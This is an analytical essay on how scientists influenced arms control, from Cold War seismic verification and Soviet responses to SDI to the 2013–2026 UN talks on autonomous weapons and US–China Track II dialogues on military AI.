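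One of Romney's mistakes was to assume that a bomb would shake the ground equally hard everywhere. He related an explosion's magnitude *m* to its yield *Y* in kilotons by the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, which puts a 19-kiloton bomb at magnitude 4.75. Later measurements in Nevada gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, so only about 10 kilotons would produce the same magnitude. At the main Soviet site the relation was *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so 2.5 kilotons would produce it. Soviet tests were therefore much easier to detect than the Americans had inferred from their own tests.

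In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold. American officials believed it would allow explosions of up to about 20 kilotons. But it would have limited the Soviets at their main test site to explosions about a quarter as large as those the Americans could set off in Nevada.

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, raised a different problem, which was that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb inside a large enough underground cavity. The surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Late in 1959 Latter and Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented the theory to the Soviets in Geneva. Bethe recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned that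 the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviets accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

Small chemical explosions in cavities supported Latter's theory, though the cavities muffled the seismic signal by a factor of less than 300. Building a cavity for a nuclear test was harder. The Americans planned to spend $3.2 million on one for an explosion of only 100 tons, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction. A cheating country would also have had to hide the digging.

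The idea still did a lot of damage to the negotiations, because supporters of a ban could not prove that the Soviet Union would never dig such a hole. Richards and Zavales trace much of the trouble to governments asking scientists both how small an explosion a network could detect and whether that was good enough. The second question depends on how much risk a country will accept. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a study of the worldwide earthquake-recording network that the United States began to build in 1960, finds that politics was influencing the scientific arguments on both sides by 1959.

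### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The negotiators were left arguing over how many inspections to allow. In 1960 the Americans wanted to visit about 30% of unidentified events, which they took to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. A quota like this can deter cheating because developing a weapon usually takes several tests. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, a country would have a 70% chance of getting away with one test but a 17% chance with five.

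Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year, while Khrushchev was offering two or three and refused to allow more. Better data had weakened the American case for eight to ten. In 1962 American officials estimated that only 10 to 15 events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. Three inspections would have covered 20 to 30% of them, close to the share the United States had asked for two years earlier. But by then the United States had dropped the threshold and wanted to ban smaller tests too, which would have increased the number of suspicious events.

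The remaining gap was small, which suggests that seismology was not the main obstacle. American senators had little reason to trust the Soviet Union, which had ended the pause in September 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had clearly been preparing for some time. Kennedy probably could not have got a complete ban through the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted his number.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement, and Khrushchev eventually dropped his demand for a halt to underground testing. In July 1963 the American negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete ban. Their only seismologist, Frank Press, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts but was told that they were all out of town or unavailable. Within days the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had settled on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere,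 in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each country could detect such tests from outside the country conducting them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive underground testing programme. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which the protesters had feared most, but hardly slowed the development of weapons. Knopf finds in other cases too that protest movements helped to decide what governments negotiated about but had little influence on the terms.

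By the late 1960s seismologists could provide the verification the United States had wanted in 1963, but the country went on testing. Apart from some brief talks in the late 1970s, better verification did not revive the idea of a complete ban, as it should have if verification had been the real objection.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and refused to join. US officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and did not need more, and that they might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan.

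That October the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov met Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, at a conference in Copenhagen. In *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), von Hippel recalls Velikhov suggesting that the Soviet Union might invite outsiders to check that it was not testing. The suggestion was remarkable because the Soviet government had spent years haggling over three inspections.

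Von Hippel found three possible partners. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation where the physicist Thomas Cochran worked. In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations around each country's main test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, and the first American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

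They began installing three stations around the site, with instruments that could record the higher frequencies at which small explosions stand out. Later they lowered permanent seismometers into holes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise. The first recordings contained earthquakes but no tests.

The seismologists had moved faster than the Soviet leadership. Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor nuclear activities. When Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov had good reason to enjoy telling this story, which may be incomplete. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that Velikhov spent a weekend seeking government approval before he signed the agreement.

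In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters had been showing Congress recordings from stations in Kazakhstan. But the Senate did not agree, the administration went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 after holding back alone for 18 months. Experts had used the stations to answer the charge of cheating, but this did not change what the Reagan administration wanted. In the terms used at the start, they had raised *p*, the chance that the rival would hold back, for a government that preferred to race even if *p* was 100%.

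Congress forced a halt to US nuclear testing in October 1992. Von Hippel and his colleagues attribute this to pressure that had been building since the monitoring began. By then, however, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and senators could more easily do without new warheads. In 1996, negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force because the United States and eight other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

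### Velikhov and the answer to Star Wars

Velikhov's influence extended well beyond the seismic stations. He was a vice president of the Academy of Sciences and had worked on high-powered lasers, so Soviet leaders had already asked him to help review proposals for missile defences in space. He accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser to him soon afterwards.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista argues that people like Velikhov, working with Western scientists, helped change Soviet policy, whereas many observers gave the Reagan administration all the credit for ending the Cold War. Evangelista's strongest evidence concerns the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the space-based missile defence that Reagan proposed in March 1983 and critics called Star Wars.

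Soon after Reagan's speech, Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists to study the problem and talk to Americans. His deputy, Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute, led studies that recommended cheap ways to defeat SDI instead of copying it. American physicists had made the same point about missile defences since the 1960s, partly at the Pugwash meetings. Velikhov also took the argument to the American public, publishing a critique of space weapons in the Washington Post in June 1984 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

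Soviet negotiators refused to reduce their missiles while SDI continued, because an American defence would be more effective against a smaller Soviet force. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Soviets that reductions would instead undermine SDI, because Americans would see no reason to pay for it once both sides were reducing their missiles (Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). Gorbachev was not yet convinced. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he offered deep cuts, but withdrew them when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

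Andrei Sakharov returned to Moscow after this summit from years of internal exile, which had prevented him from speaking publicly about arms control since 1979. On 11 February 1987 Stone and von Hippel visited him at his apartment, and Stone repeated his argument. Sakharov said he already planned to make the same case at an international forum three days later. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent a transcript to Gorbachev. Somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined facts in it about the balance of forces.

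At the forum, Sakharov said that SDI would collapse because it was expensive and would not work. He also said that the Soviet Union should accept cuts in strategic missiles if Reagan did. On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for an agreement on SDI. He and Reagan signed the treaty eliminating those missiles in December, and it took effect in June 1988.

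The announcement came two weeks after the speech, but Sakharov was probably not the cause. Others had been giving Gorbachev the same advice in private. Gorbachev also did only part of what Sakharov wanted, since he still linked cuts in long-range missiles to limits on SDI. Sakharov may have helped mainly by making the position easier to defend in public, because nobody could call the chief dissident among Soviet weapons designers naive about the technology.

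### The Soviet response in the archives

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig tested these accounts against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. He found that the scientists had good access but did not at first succeed. An official commission under Velikhov had concluded that the United States was unlikely to have even prototypes of the most advanced SDI weapons before about 2000. Yet on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. The defence industry had seen SDI as a chance to get more money. The sceptical reports may even have helped the industry, because they recommended further research on lasers and similar weapons.

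Soviet policy changed over the next two years. Two days after Reykjavik the Politburo asked for plans to defeat an American defence, and the military and industry presented them in July 1987. Engineers suggested missiles that would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to shoot them down, or rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Another design split a missile into several smaller ones early in flight, to give the defence more targets. Other plans were to attack American satellites. Most of this used proven technology and was fairly cheap. The Soviet Union never had to put the missile plans into effect, but Podvig thinks that having them gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles.

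This supports what Velikhov and Sagdeev had recommended, but it doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. The military and the defence industry drew up the plans after the Politburo asked for them, and some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier. The scientists had also been giving their advice for several years before the government took it. Podvig gives as much weight to the negotiations with the United States, which gave Gorbachev an alternative to a build-up and made space weapons a diplomatic embarrassment. In February 1987 officials cancelled weapons experiments on Skif-DM, a huge spacecraft built to prepare for a laser weapon. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error.

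### Other reasons for Gorbachev's choices

Economic strain is the most popular rival explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that economic decline had made the Soviet Union's old foreign policy too expensive. Some of Reagan's supporters add that SDI drove up the cost. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, makes the milder claim in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the program played some part in ending the Cold War.

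Podvig found little support for the idea that SDI broke the Soviet economy. Most of the costly projects in the Soviet response had existed before 1983, and few of the others got past plans on paper. Soviet officials rarely discussed moving money to the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions on SDI. Still, military spending was a burden, and it gave any Soviet leader a reason to look for a way to reduce it. That burden does less to explain why the leadership chose an expensive imitation of SDI in 1985 but cheap countermeasures in 1987, since the economy was weak in both years.

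Gorbachev may also have wanted restraint before he heard the scientists' case for it. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev and his allies promoted new strategic ideas because these suited their domestic reforms, which required cheaper military policies and calmer relations with the West. They could do so largely because the armed forces had lost much of their political power. On this view, Gorbachev promoted Velikhov because he liked what Velikhov said, as a realist would expect.

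An exchange from 1987 fits this explanation well. In October, von Hippel and three West European researchers wrote to Gorbachev proposing that both sides in Europe reduce their tanks, strike aircraft and artillery to equal levels, well below those of the weaker side. Gorbachev replied that this was very close to his government's own view, and in December 1988 he announced unilateral cuts that included 5,000 tanks. He seems to have already held this view before he read the letter, and Soviet analysts had already been recommending similar ideas.

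But scientists had some influence before Gorbachev. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov stopped tests of anti-satellite weapons, which Podvig attributes partly to an international campaign by scientists. Gorbachev's aims also do not explain how he came to believe that he could safely ignore SDI. Even if he wanted to cut missiles, he needed someone to tell him whether a smaller force could still get through American defenses.

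Protest may have affected both governments. Knopf finds that the American movement to freeze the nuclear arms race, which drew about a million people to New York in June 1982, pushed Reagan into talks earlier than he had planned. The movement never got the freeze adopted. Von Hippel believes that it also showed Gorbachev and his advisers that the arms industry did not control everything in Washington. If so, protest made the scientists' advice more persuasive, because unilateral Soviet restraint was worth trying only if some Americans might respond.

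### Why access counted for more in Moscow

Velikhov needed about two months to get foreign instruments into Kazakhstan, while American supporters of a test moratorium needed six years to get one through Congress. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista attributes this kind of difference to how centralised a government is. Outsiders have many ways into a decentralised government like that of the United States, but they compete with others seeking influence, and winning over one part of the government is rarely enough to change policy. A centralised state has few ways in, but advice that reaches the leader can quickly become policy because opponents have few means of blocking it. This favoured Soviet scientists, whose prestige gave them unusual access to the leadership.

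Access of this kind does not always lead to restraint. Ovchinnikov used his access to promote biological weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet government was also less unified than the theory suggests, since in 1985 the defence industry got its programmes approved despite doubts among political and military leaders.

Evangelista's best evidence comes from the period after 1989, when the Soviet system had loosened. Soviet scientists and their Western partners could campaign much more freely, but they had less success in getting their policies carried out. Podvig describes a similar change inside the government. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end work on an anti-satellite weapon, but the defence industry resisted, and the weapon entered service in April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union broke up.

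## Scientists and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The scientists who wanted limits on autonomous weapons took their case to a UN forum of more than 120 governments, any of which can block a decision. Velikhov had got foreign instruments into Kazakhstan by persuading one leader and a few people around him. The scientists launched a campaign in 2013 and got the subject onto the forum's agenda within a year. By November 2026, about 100 governments wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. That month's conference agreed only to spend two more years on a text that may not be legally binding.

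### How the subject reached Geneva

Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Roboticists were among the first to object to this. In 2009 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded a committee to press for limits on armed robots, and in 2012 lawyers at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School called for a ban. Early in 2013 a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which many AI researchers supported. Late that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

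The convention dates from 1980 and restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its five protocols set rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The campaigners wanted a new protocol for autonomous weapons. Belfield says AI researchers played key roles in persuading arms control organisations to take up the issue and in starting the UN process. Governments quickly agreed to discuss the issue under the convention, which supports his account, though agreeing to a discussion required very little of them.

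Informal meetings of experts followed in Geneva from 2014 to 2016. At the first meeting, only Cuba, Pakistan, Egypt, Ecuador and the Vatican backed a ban, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and about 4,500 of them had signed it by 2020. They argued mainly on strategic grounds that an arms race was almost inevitable if any major power pushed ahead, and that the weapons would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators because they needed no rare materials. Meselson had made much the same argument about germ weapons in 1969.

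In August 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies sent the convention a second letter, asking governments to find a way to prevent such a race. By then the parties had replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the group's name, national delegations do the negotiating, and independent scientists can only advise and lobby them.

Some researchers also threatened to withhold their work. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, which had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The institute soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. Google employees won a similar concession from their company that year. But a university that depends on foreign collaborators is easier to influence than a government, and South Korea was one of the main opponents of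 treaty negotiations in Geneva that summer.

### A forum where one objection is enough

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. A government that would be content with no agreement can therefore hold out until the others lower their demands. But any protocol that did pass would have the consent of the states that build the weapons.

Supporters of earlier bans sometimes gave up on this bargain and negotiated treaties outside the convention, on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. The convention last banned a whole type of weapon in 1995, when its parties outlawed lasers designed to blind people.

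By the summer of 2018, 26 states wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* names Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations. The next year all 125 parties accepted guiding principles confirming that international law applies in full to future weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Germany's foreign minister called this the first broad consensus on red lines, according to Telegraf's *Германия выступает против создания роботов-убийц*. This overstated the agreement, since the principles mostly restated duties that governments already had and did not prohibit any weapon.

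At the convention's review conference in December 2021, for the first time a majority of the parties wanted curbs, but opposition led by the United States and Russia again prevented negotiations. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying whether the instrument would be a treaty.

### The draft text and the vote in New York

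The group finished in early September 2026. All 128 parties accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had removed references to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The final text also covers only the laws of war rather than international law as a whole. By then 76 states supported starting treaty negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention.

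The supporters could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though these are only recommendations. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Red Cross, 163 states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

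Support had hardly changed since the committee's first vote on the subject in 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining in that vote. Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against. The United States voted in favour, and Israel and North Korea abstained, but all three had since moved into opposition. However, the two resolutions asked for different things. The 2023 resolution expressed concern and requested a report from the secretary-general, so a government could support it without expecting ever to give up a weapon.

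### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, and they wanted to finish within a year. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported binding rules in a video message on the first day. He and the president of the Red Cross had been asking since 2023 for a treaty by the end of 2026.

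Russia objected to the agenda and sought to restrict the participation of the European Union and non-governmental organisations, which delayed the start of the talks. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that, because Russia would not allow formal negotiations, delegates met informally all week without the observers it had kept out. On the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, over the exclusion of several states that were not parties to the convention. The quarrel also kept the conference from its usual review of how well governments were observing the existing protocols.

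Several states besides Russia and the United States resisted a treaty. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, however, counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty, and press reports put the number at around 100.

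A Brazilian diplomat said the supporters softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving without an agreement. At about 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, possibly but not necessarily a binding protocol. The group must again work by consensus, so the governments that refused in 2026 can refuse again.

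The timetable is closer to what the seven states wanted than to the American proposal. It may also have been the easier concession for the opponents, since they don't have to accept a treaty at the end of it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was half full or half empty. She said the way to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". The Red Cross regretted that states had missed an opportunity and urged them to act on the October resolution. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking about the weapons.

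### What the opposing governments say

Russia maintains that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that no new restrictions are needed. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* adds that the Russian delegation accused the European Union of politicising the talks. Russian officials said in 2018 that existing rules were enough, so the war in Ukraine did not create this position.

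The United States has stressed the advantages the weapons could have, such as more precise strikes. Military planners also expect them to keep soldiers out of danger and to make decisions faster than people can. In Geneva the American delegation pointed out that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of such weapons that same week, but it would not commit to a treaty. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, however, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians, the other main opponents, had stalled deliberately, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

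China says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls this calculated ambiguity. China abstained in New York and then said in Geneva that it was open to a protocol. Russian and American opposition there made it unlikely that China would have to act on that statement.

The campaign's own lawyers partly support the claim that existing law is enough. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked how a user could make these judgments without knowing what the weapon would hit, or where or when (Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*). A Russian or American lawyer could reply that an attack made without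 that knowledge is already illegal, so a treaty would add nothing.

However, the existing rules do not specify how much a user must know or how closely a person must supervise the machine, so states can accept the same law and disagree about which weapons it permits. The Red Cross also wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even those that might be accurate enough to satisfy the existing rules. Such a ban would clearly be new law, and the case for it is mainly ethical.

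### The summit in A Coruña

Governments could also accept limits without binding themselves at the summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which deals with military AI in general. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its final document set out 20 principles that were not legally binding, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing and training.

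Only 35 of the 85 states at the 2026 REAIM summit signed its declaration at the time, according to ThePrint. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, both had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, and the United States had endorsed the second summit's in 2024. More than 50 states supported the first document and more than 60 the second.

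Several governments were reluctant to sign joint statements, partly because of quarrels between the United States and its European allies. Victoria Waldersee of Reuters also described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" over accepting restrictions (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

The summits also offer a fairly direct measure of expert influence, because an expert commission attached to them had published five core recommendations in September 2025. The A Coruña document adopted the two that governments could interpret for themselves, which were to base military AI on law and ethics and to have national policies that keep humans responsible. It left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The forum and the network would have cost money to maintain.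 On the nuclear agreement, RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state had opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

### Why the military powers did not move

The experts probably put autonomous weapons on the agenda, and without them governments might have started discussing the issue much later. They also played some part in increasing the number of states that support restrictions from five in 2014 to about 100 in 2026, although the first figure counts supporters of an outright ban and the second includes governments that would accept something milder. But most of these governments do not make autonomous weapons and would give up little under a treaty.

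Great-power interest explains the rest of the pattern fairly well. The main opponents have large arms industries and are investing in autonomous weapons. In October 2026, a few weeks before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Ukraine is one exception, because it was among the states open to a new protocol despite having more immediate use for these weapons than almost any other country. But a government can safely support a treaty it expects Russia to block, so Ukraine's position is weak evidence of what it would sign.

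Governments have another reason to hold back from an agreement, which is that compliance would be hard to verify. The same drone can fly under remote control or choose its own targets depending on its software, and an inspector cannot see the difference from outside. Even a complete record of an attack might not show whether the person who approved it had considered the target or merely pressed a button. Verification would be more like inspecting vaccine factories for biological weapons than counting missile defence radars by satellite.

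Verification was probably not the main obstacle. Russia and the United States said they objected to binding rules as such, and they helped remove the references to traceability and explainability from the September text, although both properties would make it easier to establish what a weapon had done. Opponents concerned mainly about verification would have had good reason to ask for better means of checking. A reliable inspection method might still win over a hesitant government such as Japan's, but it would probably not have changed the result in 2026.

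Disagreement over definitions is an even weaker explanation for the lack of a treaty. For years delegates could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon, which gave opponents a respectable reason for delay. In September 2026 all 128 parties accepted a common description, but two months later the same governments still refused to negotiate a treaty. Some may have accepted the description only because it did not commit them to anything, but that would also suggest the disagreement was about obligations.

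The experts' choice of argument may have mattered more. The 2015 letter warned of an arms race and of cheap weapons in the wrong hands, dangers that a defence ministry can weigh. In Geneva the campaign and the Red Cross relied more on the protection of civilians and the wrongness of letting a machine decide to kill. Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology could not fix this and called it "a moral red line". No improvement in accuracy can refute this kind of argument, but it makes racing less attractive only to a government that shares the moral view or fears voters who do. AI researchers also have no special authority on the moral question, though they do on whether a system will behave as its makers intend.

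A more strategic campaign would have had its own problems. Nixon could accept Meselson's argument because the United States had nuclear weapons and its armed services had little use for biological weapons. Armed forces today want autonomous weapons, and no other weapon obviously makes them unnecessary. The warning that anyone can build them may encourage a government to race, because it makes going without them look more dangerous. Perhaps the best strategic argument is that commanders need to know what their own weapons will do. Yet Russia and the United States also had predictability and reliability removed from the text, which suggests that they did not want outsiders setting the standard, whatever their own forces might require.

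Fighting in Ukraine and elsewhere has made autonomous weapons more attractive. Jamming can cut the radio link to a remotely controlled drone, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful. Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of machines instead of piloting each one. People still make most decisions to strike, and The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The main opponents of negotiations were already refusing to negotiate in 2018, so battlefield use cannot explain why the talks failed that year. It has probably hardened their refusal since, and has given campaigners evidence of harm that they lacked before. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but people still controlled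 most of those drones, so the figure is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

In 2020 Belfield thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at a similar stage. Each of those produced a treaty in about five years. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could now follow their example and negotiate through the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. Spoljaric argues that such treaties change government policy and arms companies' choices even when some states stay out. But diplomats warned in News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) that a ban would be of little use if it covered only countries that made no autonomous weapons. Landmines had been in use for decades, and many armies had decided they could manage without them. Few armies that are buying autonomous weapons have decided the same, so a treaty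 among willing states would probably affect the race only if it later made the weapons harder to sell or more embarrassing to use.

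## Unofficial US–China talks and human control of military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep AI from carrying out major military actions on its own. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI in private since 2019, and one participant in such talks says they made the nuclear declaration possible.

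### How unofficial talks reach governments

Think tanks and universities organise most Track II meetings. Participants include academics, retired officers, former diplomats and sometimes employees of technology companies. They speak for themselves and try to work out recommendations that both governments might accept. Afterwards they brief officials they know or write papers, and some of the Americans later return to government.

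Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people are more candid in these meetings because they do not have to reach a public consensus. The Chinese and American participants she met felt that AI was making both countries vulnerable.

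Governments also use the meetings to test their own ideas. China cut off talks between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that the administration used Track II meetings to try out ideas for resuming the talks, including how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss. It then took the results into formal negotiations. At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks.

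An official who makes a proposal openly risks a public refusal and shows the other side how much his government wants a deal. Opponents at home may also accuse him of weakness. If a retired general makes the same proposal in unofficial talks, his government can disown it, but this also makes the proposal poor evidence of what the government will do. Deniable talks can therefore help two governments find terms, but they do less to raise *p*, a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back.

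Beran's account is better evidence than most claims about Track II because she used the channel herself. But the Biden administration already wanted to resume the military talks. The experts delivered its proposal and may have brought back a useful answer, but nothing in her account suggests that they changed what either government expected to gain from competing.

Scott Kennedy, who takes part in unofficial economic talks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told KPBS that such meetings can gain time and lay groundwork but need some support from both governments. Some participants complained that the Trump administration engaged with them less than its predecessors had.

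### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Its best-known early participants were John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In December 2020 Allen and Fu published a joint essay on how the two countries could reduce the dangers of military AI, in which they discussed putting some targets off limits.

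The dialogue continued during the break in official military contacts. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draw on seven years of these discussions. Both had worked in the Obama White House, Hass on China and Edelman on technology. By 2026 the participants were discussing AI-enabled cyber and biological threats as well as national security more generally. Both sides found the dialogue worth continuing for seven years, but that does not show that either government acted on it.

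The Chinese participants' access to decision-makers is harder to judge. Fu left the foreign ministry in 2013 and spent five years chairing the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. The Tsinghua centre also employs Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel who worked on international cooperation at the defence ministry. People with such careers know serving officials and can probably get a paper to them. Xi and the Central Military Commission, through which he commands the armed forces, may still not take the participants' advice.

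Chinese scholars can send internal reports to their leaders, but the government rarely releases them. Historians were eventually able to trace Velikhov's advice to Gorbachev through Soviet records and memoirs. No comparable sources are available for Fu or her colleagues, so the case for their influence rests mostly on their former jobs.

Chinese experts also generally need permission for regular contact with foreigners on a subject this sensitive, so their attendance suggests that Beijing approves of the talks or at least tolerates them. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reports that Track II talks on AI had backing at the highest level. Such backing gives the Chinese experts a better chance of being heard at home, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they are shaping policy or explaining it to the Americans.

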